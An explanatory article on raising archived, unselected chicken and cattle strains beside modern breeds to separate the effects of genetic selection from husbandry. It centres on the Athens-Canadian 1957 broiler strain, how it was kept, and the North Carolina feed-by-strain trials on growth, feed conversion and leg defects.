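# Raising archived, unselected livestock beside modern breeds to identify harms caused by selection

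## Why farm records cannot separate breeding from husbandry

Breeders have changed farm animals greatly since the 1950s. Meat chickens grow faster, dairy cows give more milk and sows bear larger litters. Over the same decades, farmers changed the feed, buildings, medicines and daily routine. Modern animals have health problems that people often blame on breeding, such as weak legs in chickens. To find out whether breeding is the cause, researchers can raise animals from an old, unselected population next to modern ones and compare them. A few universities and research stations have kept such populations alive or stored frozen semen to breed them again.

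The best-known case is the broiler, a chicken raised for meat. For *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* (2003), Havenstein, Ferket and Qureshi raised the Ross 308, a commercial bird of 2001, alongside the Athens-Canadian Randombred Control, which represents the broilers of 1957. At 42 days, the modern birds on 2001 feed weighed 2,672 grams on average, and the old birds on 1957 feed weighed 539 grams. Few birds of either strain died, but the old strain's mortality was about half the modern strain's.

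A modern broiler is about five times as heavy at six weeks as one from 1957, and more likely to die. The two weights cannot show whether this is due to genes or husbandry, because the two groups differed in both. The modern birds ate crumbles and pellets made to a 2001 recipe, while the old birds ate a mash typical of 1957.

### Selection, side effects and husbandry

Selection means choosing which animals become parents. A breeder who wants heavier chickens weighs the flock and breeds from the heaviest birds. Heritability determines how much of the parents' advantage their offspring inherit. It is the share of the differences between animals' records that comes from differences in the genes they can pass on. Rendel and Robertson (1950), in *Estimation of genetic gain in milk yield by selection*, used a heritability of 0.25 for milk yield in a single lactation (the milking period that follows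 a calving). At that heritability, a cow that gives 100 gallons more than another has, on average, a breeding value about 25 gallons higher. Such gains add up over generations. A population's genetic trend is the change in its average genetic value for a trait between two dates.

Breeders select on a few traits, but other traits change too, because many genes affect more than one part of the body. Geneticists call this a correlated response. In *Estimation, effectiveness and opportunities of long term genetic improvement in animals*, Hill (2008) describes how the genetic trend towards more milk in British dairy cattle came with genetic trends towards thinner and less fertile cows. Correlated responses can also be harmless or even welcome.

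Husbandry is everything people do to an animal other than breeding it, including feed, housing, climate, medication and handling. It can change results greatly even when the genes stay the same. UF/IFAS, the University of Florida's agricultural extension service, describes dramatic differences in performance between American poultry farms that belong to the same company, are in the same region and use the same feed and genetics. It attributes the differences to the managers' skill.

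Over several decades, genes and husbandry both change, each partly because of the other. Hill gives the example of cereals. Plant breeders shortened the straw, so farmers could apply more fertiliser without the crop falling over. Much of the higher yield of modern varieties depends on this combination, and it makes little sense to ask how much is due to each part. Similarly, a chicken that can grow quickly makes good use of a rich feed, and once farmers have adopted that feed, breeders pick the birds that do best on it.

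### What the records contain

A fall in mortality over time does not show that chickens have become hardier. American broiler mortality fell from 7 percent in 1955 to 5 percent in 2000, according to the National Chicken Council's *1925 to Present* (2022), but when Havenstein and his colleagues raised a modern strain beside an unselected one, the modern birds died at the higher rate.

Part of the fall in mortality arises because farmers now slaughter chickens younger, at 47 days in 2000 compared with 70 days in 1955, which leaves less time for birds to die before slaughter. Dividing mortality by days of life gives about 0.10 percent a day in 1955, 0.11 percent in 2000 and 0.13 percent in 2024, which shows no improvement. This correction is crude because the risk of death varies with age, and it still doesn't separate the effects of breeding from those of husbandry.

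Barbosa (1981), in *Estimation of Response to Selection in Beef Cattle*, writes the problem as p = g + e, where p is the yearly change a farmer observes in a trait's average, g is the part due to selection and e is the part due to the environment. Farm records give only p. Suppose mortality falls by two percentage points. Selection may have had no effect while better husbandry lowered mortality by two points, or selection may have raised it by three points while better husbandry lowered it by five. The records would be the same in both cases, so they could not reveal the harm selection did in the second.

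Environmental change includes more than feed and medicine. Barbosa includes changes in the herd's age, in how people collect data and in staff. For dairy herds, Rendel and Robertson point to owners' growing skill, better feeding since the 1920s, and two world wars that lowered yields, which recovered after each war.

There is a tempting way around this. A cow keeps the same genes all her life, so a change in her yield from one year to the next ought to reveal the change in management. But she also gets older, and cows give more milk in their second lactation than in their first. Rendel and Robertson showed why the method fails. Let g be the yearly genetic gain of the herd, m the yearly improvement in management and a the effect of one more year of age. Three comparisons are then available:

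- The average yield of the herd rises by g + m a year.
- The yield of an individual cow rises by a + m from her first lactation to her second.
- Within one year, cows in their second lactation outyield cows in their first by a − g, because they are a year older but were born a year earlier, with less improved genes.

The third equation is the second minus the first, so there are only two independent equations for three unknowns: genes, management and age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the herd gains 10 gallons a year and each cow gains 60. If management accounts for all 10 gallons of the herd's gain, the age effect is 50. If genes account for all 10, the age effect is 60. Both explanations fit every record on the farm.

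Taking the age effect from another herd does not help much, because heavily fed cows mature earlier and show a smaller age effect. Rendel and Robertson called such indirect estimates of genetic gain "useless". An age correction that is wrong by half a percent shifts the estimated gain by half a percent a year, a large error when the real trends were only around 0.75 percent a year.

One could also hold husbandry constant for decades, so that any change in a trait's average had to be genetic. Hill thinks this is feasible for fruit flies kept at a fixed temperature on a single food, but only for robust traits such as bristle number. It is already difficult for litter size in laboratory mice. The nearest equivalent for livestock is a test station where conditions are kept as steady as possible, but diseases and feed quality may still change.

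### Raising old and new animals together

Researchers can solve this problem by comparing animals raised at the same time instead of animals from different periods. If old and new strains hatch together, live in the same building, eat the same feed and have the same keepers, husbandry cannot explain an average difference between them.

*Differences in gut bacterial community composition* compared 62 modern Cobb breeder chickens with 84 birds of an Israeli line unselected since 1986, all kept in one shed with the same feed and handlers from hatching. *Host genetics drives differences in cecal microbiota composition and immune traits*, by another team, compared four lines of laying hens, including one selected line and one unselected line from the same base population. The team sent all the eggs to one hatchery, assigned the birds to their places at random, and shuffled them again on day 22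 to keep differences between cages from biasing the results. Hill adds that the parents should be of similar age, since a mother's age can affect her young.

A comparison on one feed measures the effect of the genes on that feed. To learn what the feed does, researchers need a strain-by-feed factorial, an experiment that raises each strain on each feed. It has four groups:

| | Old feed | New feed |
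|---|---|---|
| **Old strain** | A | B |
| **New strain** | C | D |

Each pair of groups answers a different question:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| A with C | Effect of the new genes on the old feed |
| B with D | Effect of the new genes on the new feed |
| A with B | Effect of the new feed on old birds |
| C with D | Effect of the new feed on modern birds |
| A with D | Both changes together, with no way to divide them |

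Farm records contain at best something like group A, from the 1950s, and group D, from today. Groups B and C never existed on commercial farms, so researchers have to create them.

All four groups are also necessary because the combined effect of new genes and new husbandry may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Imagine that 2 birds in 100 die in group A, 3 in group B, 3 in group C and 8 in group D. The new feed alone adds one death and the new genes alone add one, but together they add six. Four of those six deaths come from an interaction, an effect that appears only when the new genes and the new husbandry occur together. A farmer could prevent those four deaths by going back to either the old strain or the old feed.

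The design varies the feed but no other part of the husbandry. Birds in group A eat a 1950s diet but live in the researchers' building, with present-day hygiene and diseases. The difference between groups A and D may therefore differ from the change that occurred on farms.

### Three ways to keep the past available

Comparing old livestock with modern breeds requires the old animals, or at least their genes. The most direct source is a control strain, a population bred without deliberate selection so that it stays close to what it was when founded. Most control strains are random-bred, meaning their keepers mate animals at random, usually with rules that limit inbreeding. The University of Arkansas, for instance, keeps the Athens-Canadian strain and random-bred strains that represent the broilers of the 1990s and of 2015. The university mates them at random in each generation and avoids pairing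 full or half siblings, as *Effects of Cyclic Chronic Heat Stress on the Expression of Nutrient Transporters* describes.

With a living strain, researchers can study whole animals of the old type at any age. But the strain is expensive to keep, and chance alters its genes a little in every generation. Natural selection also continues even when the keepers select nothing. Hill is particularly concerned about strains founded from the best stock of their day, which may have declined since. The gap between old and new would then exaggerate what breeders have achieved. He notes that geneticists have argued at length over whether selected animals improved or their controls declined.

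Frozen semen avoids most of this genetic change. Hill writes that storage causes no measurable change of importance, although it is not an option for every species. Frozen semen can also maintain a whole herd of the old type. Keepers inseminate females of the period, then their daughters and granddaughters, with semen from the same old sires. This suits cattle, which are expensive to keep in the large numbers that a random-bred population needs.

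The cheaper method is to inseminate modern females, some with old semen and some with new, and compare the offspring. All the offspring get half their genes from a modern mother, so the difference between the two groups reflects only half of the genetic change. Researchers therefore double the difference, which also doubles its margin of error. According to Barbosa, the old and new sires must have passed through the same kind of selection, and the females in the two groups must be alike in age and breeding value. If the stored semen came only from the best proven bulls of the past, the comparison would overstate the genetic merit of the old population.

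This method also misses some effects. Because it works through the father, it captures only what Hill calls the additive component of the change, the effects that add up from gene to gene. And because all the mothers are modern, it can't reveal harm that comes from the mother's own genes, for example through the womb or her care of the young, until the daughters have young themselves.

### Estimating the trend from pedigrees

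Many breeders have no old animals or old semen, but they have pedigrees and performance records. With some assumptions, they can estimate a genetic trend from these.

After rejecting the indirect methods, Rendel and Robertson calculated the gain from the selection that one herd's owners had practised. They worked out how far the chosen mothers exceeded their contemporaries, multiplied this by the heritability to estimate genetic superiority, and divided the total by the generation time. The result was 3.3 gallons a year, or about 0.7 percent of the average yield. But this figure is proportional to the heritability, which came from other herds. If the true heritability were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the gain would be roughly a fifth lower. The figure also depends heavily on a single bull with an outstanding mother and 65 daughters, and without him it falls to about 1.8 gallons a year. Rendel and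 Robertson put more trust in the comparison with the best possible rate than in the figure itself.

Smith (1962), in *Estimation of genetic change in farm livestock using field records*, proposed a method that uses sires with offspring in several years. A sire's genes stay the same, while his mates come from a herd that improves genetically by g a year. His offspring get half their genes from those mates, so their average changes each year by the environmental trend plus half of g. The population average changes by the environmental trend plus all of g. Subtracting the first change from the second removes the environmental trend and leaves half the genetic gain. However, breeders keep using sires whose first offspring did well. Some of those sires were lucky, so their later offspring do worse and the method overestimates the genetic trend.

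Modern breeding programmes use best linear unbiased prediction (BLUP), which estimates the breeding value of every animal in a pedigree at once. Hill reports that the milk yield of American Holstein cows rose from roughly 6,000 to 12,000 kilograms over almost 50 years, and that about half of the rise was genetic according to such estimates. He considers BLUP excellent for ranking animals that lived at about the same time, but he is more cautious about using it over many generations, because it is unbiased only if the heritabilities are known without error, and mistakes accumulate. The method also needs generations that overlap. Dairy bulls link one period to the next because they have daughters over many years, but the links are weak in programmes that replace their breeding stock every year.

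The more serious limit for studying harms is that these calculations can use only what people recorded at the time. Breeders recorded weight and milk because they were selecting for them, but they often had no reason to record a side effect until it had become a problem. If nobody scored chickens' legs in 1957, no statistical method can recover a trend in leg health from the records. A researcher with live birds from both the archived and modern strains can examine their legs today.

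## How a 1950s chicken strain was made and kept unselected

Researchers have used the Athens-Canadian strain in more than 100 papers to represent the meat chickens of the 1950s. How well it represents them depends on which birds its breeders started with and how much the strain has changed since.

### Four stocks crossed in Ottawa

Canadian poultry breeders used to enter their hens in official laying tests. According to *Government involvement in poultry breeding* (Hunton, 2013), the results depended at least as much on the breeder's skill in rearing and choosing the birds as on the birds' genes. Federal geneticists in Ottawa kept unselected hens beside the ones they selected to separate the effects of selection from those of husbandry.

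Two of these geneticists, Ed Merritt and Robb Gowe, made a control strain of meat chickens, the Ottawa Meat Control. According to Nudds, in *Celebrating Genetic Progress*, they started with four meat stocks, three commercial and one experimental. They crossed these in pairs, then crossed the two kinds of offspring with each other, so that every chick had all four stocks among its grandparents. From then on they mated the birds at random. White Cornish and Wyandotte chickens were among the ancestors, according to Collins, Kiepper and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of 1950s to the 2012 High Yielding Broiler*, and the strain still has four comb shapes. It is therefore a blend of the period's meat chickens and doesn't match any single bird that farmers could buy.

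*History of the Athens Canadian Random Bred and the Athens Random* (Collins, Marks and colleagues, 2016) dates the strain's founding to 1955, while most comparisons with modern broilers date it to 1957. The dates probably differ because the strain was made through two rounds of crosses, which take about two years, so a project that began in 1955 would have had its first four-way birds ready for random mating in about 1957. The Poultry Site's *Immortalising An Age Old Strain Of Poultry* (2007) also gives 1957 as the year of the decision to preserve the strain. The two-year difference matters little in a comparison that spans more than four decades.

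The founders wanted to measure breeders' progress. Nudds describes a party the University of Alberta held for the strain's 50th birthday. Jim Chambers, who had worked with the strain in Ottawa, told the guests that control strains existed "to test the progress of selection" and to serve as a store of genes. Gowe also told them that selection studies without control strains "won't work". Researchers later used the strain to study the side effects of selection as well. Allan Grunder, for example, compared birds from the 1950s strain and a second Ottawa control strain of 1978 to study green muscle disease, in which part of the breast muscle dies. He concluded that the disease was related to higher body weight and that breeders should select against it.

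A breeding project of the southern American states opened a genetics laboratory in Athens, Georgia, in 1955. The laboratory received a random sample of Ottawa's birds in 1958, and these became the Athens-Canadian strain.

The University of Alberta has kept a 1957 strain since 1989, but it is less clear how the birds got there. Carney calls them a small subpopulation of the Athens-Canadian strain in *My, how you've grown…*. The proceedings of the *Genetic Preservation Summit* in Edmonton (2017) list them among the lines that came from the University of Saskatchewan. Both accounts could be true if the birds went from Athens to Saskatchewan first. If the Alberta birds descend directly from the Ottawa flock, they have been separate from the Athens birds since 1958, and each flock can serve as a check on the other. If they came from Athens in the 1980s, the two flocks share any genetic changes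 that occurred there before then.

### Rules for breeding without selection

A flock can change even when nobody means to select its parents, because the most fertile families produce more of the next generation and a keeper who picks the parents by eye may favour large or tame birds unintentionally. The University of Queensland founded a control flock in 1955, and its keepers initially used whichever males they picked up first in the yards. *The spread of genes in random mating control populations* (James, 1962) reports that from 1957 they chose males with a table of random numbers.

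Choosing parents at random removes the keeper's preferences but leaves each family's contribution to chance. One male may leave five breeding sons and another none, so the second male's genes survive only through any daughters he has in the breeding flock. In a 1959 paper that James summarises, Gowe, Robertson and Latter compared a flock whose parents the keeper draws at random from all the offspring with a pedigreed flock, in which the keeper tries to replace each sire (father) with one of his sons and each dam (mother) with one of her daughters. This prevents any one family from taking over, and merit plays no part in the choice. Merritt and Gowe maintained the Ottawa strain with a restricted pedigree system.

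The advantage of this rule shows up in the effective population size, the size of an ideal randomly mating population that would drift as fast as the real one. For M males and F females, the formulas are:

- Parents drawn at random: N_e = 4MF / (M + F)
- One son per sire and one daughter per dam: 1/N_e = 3/(16M) + 1/(16F)

James applies both formulas to a flock of 10 males and 60 females. The first row of the table shows his results, and the second shows the results of the same formulas for a larger flock.

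| Breeding birds | N_e, random choice | N_e, one son per sire and one daughter per dam |
|---|---|---|
| 10 males, 60 females | 34 | 50 |
| 50 males, 250 females | 167 | 250 |

The effective population size is much smaller than the number of birds because males are scarce. Males supply half of the next generation's genes no matter how few there are, so adding ten males slows genetic drift far more than adding ten females.

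The larger flock in the table is the minimum size that a cooperative project in the northeastern United States required for its control strains. The project also allowed each sire one breeding son and each dam one breeding daughter, and forbade matings between full or half siblings (Hicks, Shaffner and colleagues, 1967, *Genetic and Physiologic Bases for Poultry Improvement*). Not every keeper can afford so many birds. In 2007, Alberta was choosing 400 eggs a year from 300 chickens, according to The Poultry Site.

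### How far chance can move a strain

These rules slow genetic drift but cannot stop it. Each parent passes on a random half of its genes, so the average genetic value of the flock shifts a little in every generation. The shifts are as likely to go up as down, but they don't reliably cancel out. After t generations, the variance of the strain's average is approximately:

t × V_A / N_e

Here V_A is the additive genetic variance, which equals heritability times the total variance between birds. The formula treats V_A and N_e as constant.

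Suppose keepers have bred a strain with an effective population size of 100 for 45 generations, and that its body weight at six weeks has a standard deviation of 80 grams and a heritability of 0.4.

1. The total variance is 80 × 80 = 6,400.
2. The additive genetic variance is 0.4 × 6,400 = 2,560.
3. The variance from drift is 45 × 2,560 / 100 = 1,152.
4. The square root of 1,152 is about 34 grams.

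If keepers had maintained many separate copies of this strain, about two thirds of the copies would now have an average weight within 34 grams of the starting point. Carney reports that in Alberta, modern broilers outweighed the 1957 strain by about 2,200 grams at 41 days on the same feed, which is more than 60 times the drift in the example. Even if the effective population size were only 25, the drift would be 68 grams, so drift cannot explain the gap in growth.

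Drift could explain a small gap in another trait. In the example, drift comes to 0.42 standard deviations for any trait with a heritability of 0.4. If the old birds' leg bones were a third of a standard deviation stronger than the modern birds', drift in the old strain could have produced the whole difference. For a trait with a heritability of 0.1, drift comes to 0.21 standard deviations.

Raising more birds doesn't reduce the error from drift. James separates drift in a control strain's average from the error of measuring a limited number of birds, which adds a variance of V_P / T, where V_P is the total variance and T is the number of birds. With 180 birds, the measurement error in the example is about 6 grams. Raising 18,000 birds would reduce it to 0.6 grams, but the 34 grams of drift would remain, because all the birds come from the same strain and share its history.

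A single year of small effective size can also have a lasting effect. Each generation adds V_A / N_e to the variance, so one generation with an effective size of 10 adds as much drift as ten generations with an effective size of 100. This is a particular risk when a university founds a new flock from a small shipment of eggs, or when disease kills most of the males.

### Testing whether control strains have changed

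Comparing a control strain with its own past records, like comparing farm records over time, cannot separate genetic change from changes in husbandry.

The Alberta birds illustrate the difficulty. In a trial with 2005 broilers, the 1957 strain weighed 586 grams at 42 days, about 45 grams (7 percent) less than Merritt and Gowe had recorded in 1959. That loss is not much more than the drift in the example above. The strain's predicted mature weight was 2,373 grams, almost the same as the 2,383 grams that the founders had recorded at 147 days. But the researchers calculated the mature weight from a growth curve that stopped at 56 days, when the birds weighed only about 900 grams. The birds also ate a modern diet, which could have hidden a larger genetic decline if it made them grow faster.

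Alberta's 1978 strain had also become lighter, weighing 1,205 grams compared with 1,336 originally. The decline in both strains may have a shared cause, such as trial conditions or natural selection against heavy birds, but two strains are too few to tell. Drift acts on each strain independently, so it alone would move both in the same direction half the time.

Keepers of the Cornell strain, a population of egg-laying White Leghorns, looked for trends in nine traits over six years. They bred two groups a year from 50 sires and 250 dams and tested about 900 offspring annually. They found significant trends only in egg production and in a score related to eggshell quality, and only in one of the two groups. They attributed both trends to an unusually poor first year. Because the study lasted six years, it could reveal only rapid changes.

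A better method is to keep several control strains and compare them with each other every year. A change in feed or disease should affect all of them in roughly the same way, while drift would alter the differences between them. *Genetic control populations*, by two researchers from the British breeding company Thornber Brothers, reports such a comparison of six pedigreed strains over eight generations. The differences between strains stayed fairly constant, and the strains seldom changed rank. The correlation between years was 0.92 for age at sexual maturity, 1.00 for body weight and 0.96 for egg production, where 1 means that the differences between strains stayed the same. However, the variation in sexual maturity within strains increased markedly.

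This is good evidence that careful keepers can hold a strain steady for eight generations, but weaker evidence that they can do so for 45. The company planned for 50 males and 150 females per strain, which gives an effective size of about 240 under the pedigree rule. With a heritability of 0.4, the expected drift over eight generations is only 0.12 standard deviations. A strain with fewer birds and a much longer history could have drifted several times as far.

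The most direct check is to hatch birds from separate copies of one strain together and see whether they still match. The Cornell strain's keepers supplied eggs to a laboratory in Lafayette, Indiana, partly for this purpose, and researchers in Athens and Ottawa compared their birds after the 1958 transfer. Alberta's 1957 birds had 56-day weights consistent with those of the Athens-Canadian strain in the 2001 trial. How reassuring this is depends on when the two flocks separated.

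### Inbreeding and natural selection

In a closed flock, all the birds eventually become related. Geneticists measure this with the inbreeding coefficient, the chance that a bird's two copies of a gene descend from the same copy in an ancestor. It rises by about 1/(2N_e) per generation, where N_e is the flock's effective size. James calculated the coefficient from the Queensland pedigrees and found an average rise of 1.27 percent per generation, close to the 1.37 percent expected from the effective size.

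At an effective population size of 100, the inbreeding coefficient rises by 0.5 percent per generation, reaching about 20 percent after 45 generations. For comparison, the coefficient is 12.5 percent for the offspring of half siblings and 25 percent for those of full siblings. Forbidding sibling matings delays inbreeding but cannot prevent it, because more distant relatives also share ancestors.

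Inbreeding usually reduces fertility and survival, so an old strain may be frailer than the broilers of 1957 were. This would make modern birds look healthier by comparison and hide some of the harm from selection. Modern commercial broilers largely avoid this problem because breeders produce them by crossing three or four separate lines.

Natural selection can have the opposite effect, making the strain better suited to life in a research building. In the Queensland flock, the number of surviving offspring varied more between families than chance would predict, which James interprets as a sign of natural selection. The differences grew in 1957, when the chicks' feed lacked riboflavin (vitamin B2). Many chicks died, and some families apparently suffered more than others. The pedigree rule limits this effect, since a sire with three surviving sons contributes the same number of breeding males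 as a sire with thirty. But a sire with no surviving sons contributes no breeding males, and the keeper can choose only among the survivors within each family.

Martin Zuidhof, who worked with the Alberta flock, told The Poultry Site that coloured birds had begun to appear after years of random breeding. Commercial breeders had selected against coloured feathers, but some birds still carried recessive colour genes, which show only in chickens that inherit two copies. Harmful recessive genes could show up in the same way.

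### Upkeep, losses and rescues

A control strain needs new parents every generation, even when no experiment is using it. The University of Alberta's collection of old chicken lines cost $65,000 a year to maintain, which the university found too expensive. In 2013 it started a programme that lets the public adopt a hen and receive a dozen eggs every two weeks. By 2017 the fee was $150 per hen, more than 500 people had joined and another 400 were waiting, according to the *Genetic Preservation Summit*. At one hen each, 500 members would bring in $75,000, slightly more than upkeep had cost.

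Other strains have disappeared. The northeastern American project had a heavy control strain in Connecticut, made from four stocks much like the Ottawa strain, but Hicks and colleagues report that it no longer existed by 1967. The Cornell strain survived at least until then because Lafayette had taken it on. In Canada, the federal genetics programme ended in the 1990s. Nudds reports that Roy Crawford, a geneticist who gave birds to Alberta, criticised the federal agriculture department for failing to preserve its stocks.

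Even well-run strains can produce too few offspring. Thornber Brothers struggled to keep its six strains at the planned size, especially the Wyandottes, because the males produced little semen and the hens laid few eggs. When Nick Anthony arrived at the University of Arkansas in 1990, he found that staff had fed his predecessor's research lines for years without breeding them. He saved some. He told the Edmonton meeting that lines disappear "when your work is only important to you", or when their keeper can no longer justify the cost.

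Collins and colleagues wrote in 2016 that the Athens-Canadian strain may be the oldest surviving pedigreed control strain of commercial meat chickens. At that time, the University of Georgia maintained it along with the Athens Random Bred, a strain from coloured meat chickens of 1956. The University of Arkansas also keeps Athens-Canadian birds. Anthony founded two newer control strains there, one in 1995 with birds from a breeder at the Campbell Soup Company and another in 2015. The 2015 strain includes birds with woody breast (hardened breast muscle) and white striping (pale streaks in the muscle), so later researchers will be able to study these defects in live birds.

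Freezing could reduce the cost and the risk of loss, but it is difficult with chickens. The Canadian government's gene bank is developing a method that freezes the testes or ovaries of day-old chicks and later transplants them into chicks of another breed. In 2015 its researchers gave transplants to 22 birds, and the graft matured in only one, a male.

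## The North Carolina trials: 1957 and modern broilers on old and new feed

The Athens-Canadian strain is best known from two trials at North Carolina State University. Havenstein and his colleagues raised it beside a commercial broiler in 1991 and beside another in 2001. Both trials used a strain-by-feed factorial design, in which some birds of each strain ate a diet typical of 1957 and others ate a diet typical of the year of the trial.

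### Birds, pens and feeds

The modern bird in the first trial was an Arbor Acres broiler. In *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 vs 1991 broilers*, Havenstein, Ferket and colleagues (1994) divided the birds into eight groups, one for each combination of two strains, two feeds and two sexes. They used 32 pens with litter floors, arranged in four blocks of eight. Each block had one pen of each group, so a cold or draughty part of the building would affect all eight groups alike.

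The researchers weighed the birds and their feed at 21, 42, 56, 70 and 84 days. The trial had to run this long because the two strains reach market weight at very different ages. Each day, the researchers recorded every death and its cause. *Growth, livability, and feed conversion of 1957 versus 2001 broilers* describes the second trial, which used the Ross 308 as the modern bird, included both sexes and used the same weighing ages.

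To recreate the old diets, the researchers matched the energy, protein, vitamins, minerals and coccidiostats (drugs against a gut parasite) that the industry used in 1957. They also matched the form of the feed, giving the 1957 diets as mash, a loose mixture of ground ingredients. Birds on the modern diets started on crumbles (broken pellets) and later ate whole pellets.

Because the feeds in these trials differed in both recipe and form, the results cannot separate the effect of the recipe from that of pelleting. The form may well matter. In The Poultry Site's *Relevance of Rapid Growth in Broilers to Management and Genetic Aspects* (2012), Avigdor Cahaner of the Hebrew University notes that farmers can slow their birds' growth by giving them a low-energy mash.

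### Dividing the gain in weight

In the 2001 trial, the birds had these average weights at 42 days:

| | 1957 feed | 2001 feed |
|---|---|---|
| **Athens-Canadian** | 539 g | 578 g |
| **Ross 308** | 2,126 g | 2,672 g |

The modern birds on modern feed were 2,133 grams heavier than the old birds on old feed. The amount attributed to breeding depends on whether the strain or the feed changes first. If the strain changes first, weight rises by 2,126 − 539 = 1,587 grams on the old feed, and the new feed then adds 546 grams. If the feed changes first, it adds only 39 grams, and the new strain then adds 2,672 − 578 = 2,094 grams.

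| Order of the changes | Due to breeding | Due to feed |
|---|---|---|
| Strain first, then feed | 1,587 g (74%) | 546 g (26%) |
| Feed first, then strain | 2,094 g (98%) | 39 g (2%) |
| Average of the two orders | 1,840 g (86%) | 293 g (14%) |

The two orders differ by 507 grams, which is the interaction (2,133 − 1,587 − 39). It arises because the Ross broilers could turn the richer feed into growth, which the old birds could hardly do. Changing the strain first counts this weight as an effect of feed, while changing the feed first counts it as an effect of breeding. Averaging the two orders assigns half to each. No measurement could show which order is right, because the extra weight needed both the breeding and the feed, as with Hill's cereals.

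Part of the interaction comes from counting in grams. A feed that makes every bird 10 percent heavier adds 50 grams to a 500-gram bird and 200 grams to a 2,000-gram bird. In grams this looks like an interaction, although the feed had the same proportional effect on both. Logarithms avoid the problem because they turn equal percentage changes into equal differences:

1. The whole change multiplied weight by 2,672 / 539 = 4.96. The natural logarithm of 4.96 is 1.601.
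2. On the old feed, the new genes multiplied weight by 2,126 / 539 = 3.94. The logarithm is 1.372, or about 86 percent of the total.
3. On the new feed, the new genes multiplied weight by 2,672 / 578 = 4.62. The logarithm is 1.531, or about 96 percent of the total.
4. The average of the two shares is about 91 percent.

The range is narrower than before, but breed and feed still interact somewhat. The 2001 feed made the Ross broilers 26 percent heavier and the old birds only 7 percent heavier.

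The trial supports attributing anywhere from 74 to 98 percent of the increase in broiler growth since the 1950s to genetics, depending on how the interaction between genetics and feed is divided. People often cite these trials for a figure of 85 to 90 percent. That fits the two averages, 86 percent in grams and 91 percent on the logarithmic scale, but both split the interaction equally, which is a convention.

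The average is also a poor guide to what would happen if a farmer changed only one thing. Ross broilers raised on the 1957 feed would each weigh 546 grams less, a loss of 26 percent of the gain since 1957 rather than 14 percent. Giving the 2001 feed to a 1957 flock would have added almost no weight.

In the 1991 trial, the modern diet affected the strains more evenly, making the Arbor Acres birds 20 percent heavier at 42 days and the old birds 22 percent heavier on average. The new genes multiplied weight by about 3.5 and the new feed by about 1.2, which together give the 4.2-fold difference between 508 and 2,132 grams. In grams, breeding accounts for roughly 78 percent of this difference if the strains are compared on the old feed and 93 percent if they are compared on the new. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for 86 or 87 percent whichever feed is used, because the feed had nearly the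 same proportional effect on both strains.

Later writers sometimes confuse these quantities. *Updated nutritional program improves performance, carcass yield, and profitability* cites the trial for a factor of 3.5 from genetics and says that nutrition was responsible for 20 percent of the increase. But 20 percent is how much heavier the new feed made the modern birds. Feed accounted for between about 7 and 22 percent of the increase since 1957, depending on whether the change in feed or the change in genetics is counted first.

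Breeding's share of the gain also rose with age. On the old feed, it increased from 78 percent to about 89 percent by 84 days, when the modern feed made the Arbor Acres birds only 8 percent heavier. Havenstein and colleagues thought increasing leg problems probably explained why the feed's benefit shrank. If so, breeding's share rose partly because the heaviest birds were going lame.

### Feed conversion

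Feed mattered more for efficiency than for growth. The feed conversion ratio is the weight of feed eaten divided by the weight gained, so lower is better. At 42 days in the 2001 trial, the old birds had a ratio of 2.34 on the 1957 feed and 2.14 on the 2001 feed. The Ross broilers had ratios of 1.92 and 1.62. The total improvement was 0.72. Breeding accounts for 0.42 of it (58 percent) when the birds are compared on the old feed, and 0.52 (72 percent) when they are compared on the new. If we average these two estimates, feed accounts for about a third of the improvement in efficiency, compared with a seventh of the gain in weight.

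Farmers sell chickens by weight, so comparing birds at equal weights is more relevant to them. The researchers estimated that a Ross broiler on 2001 feed reached 1,815 grams at 32 days with a feed conversion ratio of 1.47, while an old bird on 1957 feed would have needed 101 days, with a ratio of 4.42. At those ratios, the modern bird would eat roughly 2.7 kilograms of feed and the old one 8 kilograms. The researchers extrapolated the old bird's figures, because they last weighed the birds at 84 days, when the old ones weighed 1,430 grams.

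### Tibial dyschondroplasia

The same arithmetic works for a harm. Tibial dyschondroplasia is a defect in which cartilage at the top of a bird's shin bone fails to turn into bone. In the 1991 trial, the researchers looked for it at 42 days with a Lixiscope, a low-intensity X-ray device that shows the bones of a live bird. They found it in these percentages of birds:

| | 1957 feed | 1991 feed |
|---|---|---|
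| **Athens-Canadian** | about 1.2% | about 1.2% |
| **Arbor Acres** | 25.6% | 48.6% |

Changing both the strain and the feed raised the incidence by 47.4 percentage points. Changing only the strain added 24.4 points, and changing only the feed added nothing. The other 23 points, almost half of the total, are the interaction, because the new feed raised the incidence only in the modern strain. Breeding's share of the increase is therefore 51 percent if the strain changes first, 100 percent if the feed changes first, and 76 percent on average.

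A more useful question about a harm is what would have prevented it. Going back to the old strain would have prevented about 47 cases per 100 modern birds, and going back to the old feed would have prevented 23. Both figures include the same 23 cases, the interaction, which required both modern genes and modern feed. A breeding company could therefore truthfully say that modern feed was necessary for nearly half of the cases, even though a critic would also be right that modern genes were necessary for almost all of them.

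Modern feed nearly doubled the defect in modern birds, but the old birds had no more of it on that feed than on mash. The feed did this damage only in birds with modern genes. A trial with modern birds alone would have missed this and made the feed look like the problem.

Drift in the old strain is very unlikely to explain the gap. Geneticists often model a yes-or-no defect as an underlying, normally distributed tendency that produces the defect above some threshold. On that model, if the tendency varies equally in both strains, the modern birds' average was about 1.6 standard deviations higher than the old birds' on the old feed and 2.2 higher on the new feed. In the earlier example, drift came to only 0.42 standard deviations for a trait with a heritability of 0.4.

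The model also helps check whether the two strains responded differently to the feed. When a defect is rare, most birds are far below the threshold, so a harmful feed produces few new cases even if it raises every bird's tendency. If the 1991 feed had raised the old birds' tendency as much as the modern birds', about 5 percent of the old birds would have had the defect. About 1.2 percent did, so the old birds seem to have been less sensitive to the feed as well as further from the threshold.

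The X-ray shows abnormal cartilage, which a bird can have without being visibly lame, so the percentages are not rates of lameness. But Havenstein and colleagues also found the defect was more severe on the modern feed.

The trial results also don't describe today's broilers, because breeders have since selected against tibial dyschondroplasia. Siegel, Barger and Siewerdt (2019), in *Limb Health in Broiler Breeding*, analysed records from three purebred lines, each with about 1.4 to 1.5 million birds. Barger and Siewerdt worked for Cobb-Vantress, a breeding company. The heritability of the defect was only 0.13 to 0.18, but over 14 years the genetic tendency towards it fell steadily in two of the lines. In the third it levelled off after falling by one genetic standard deviation. In the same lines, body weight at a fixed age rose by 44 to 58 grams a year, so breeders could reduce the defect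 while continuing to select for growth.

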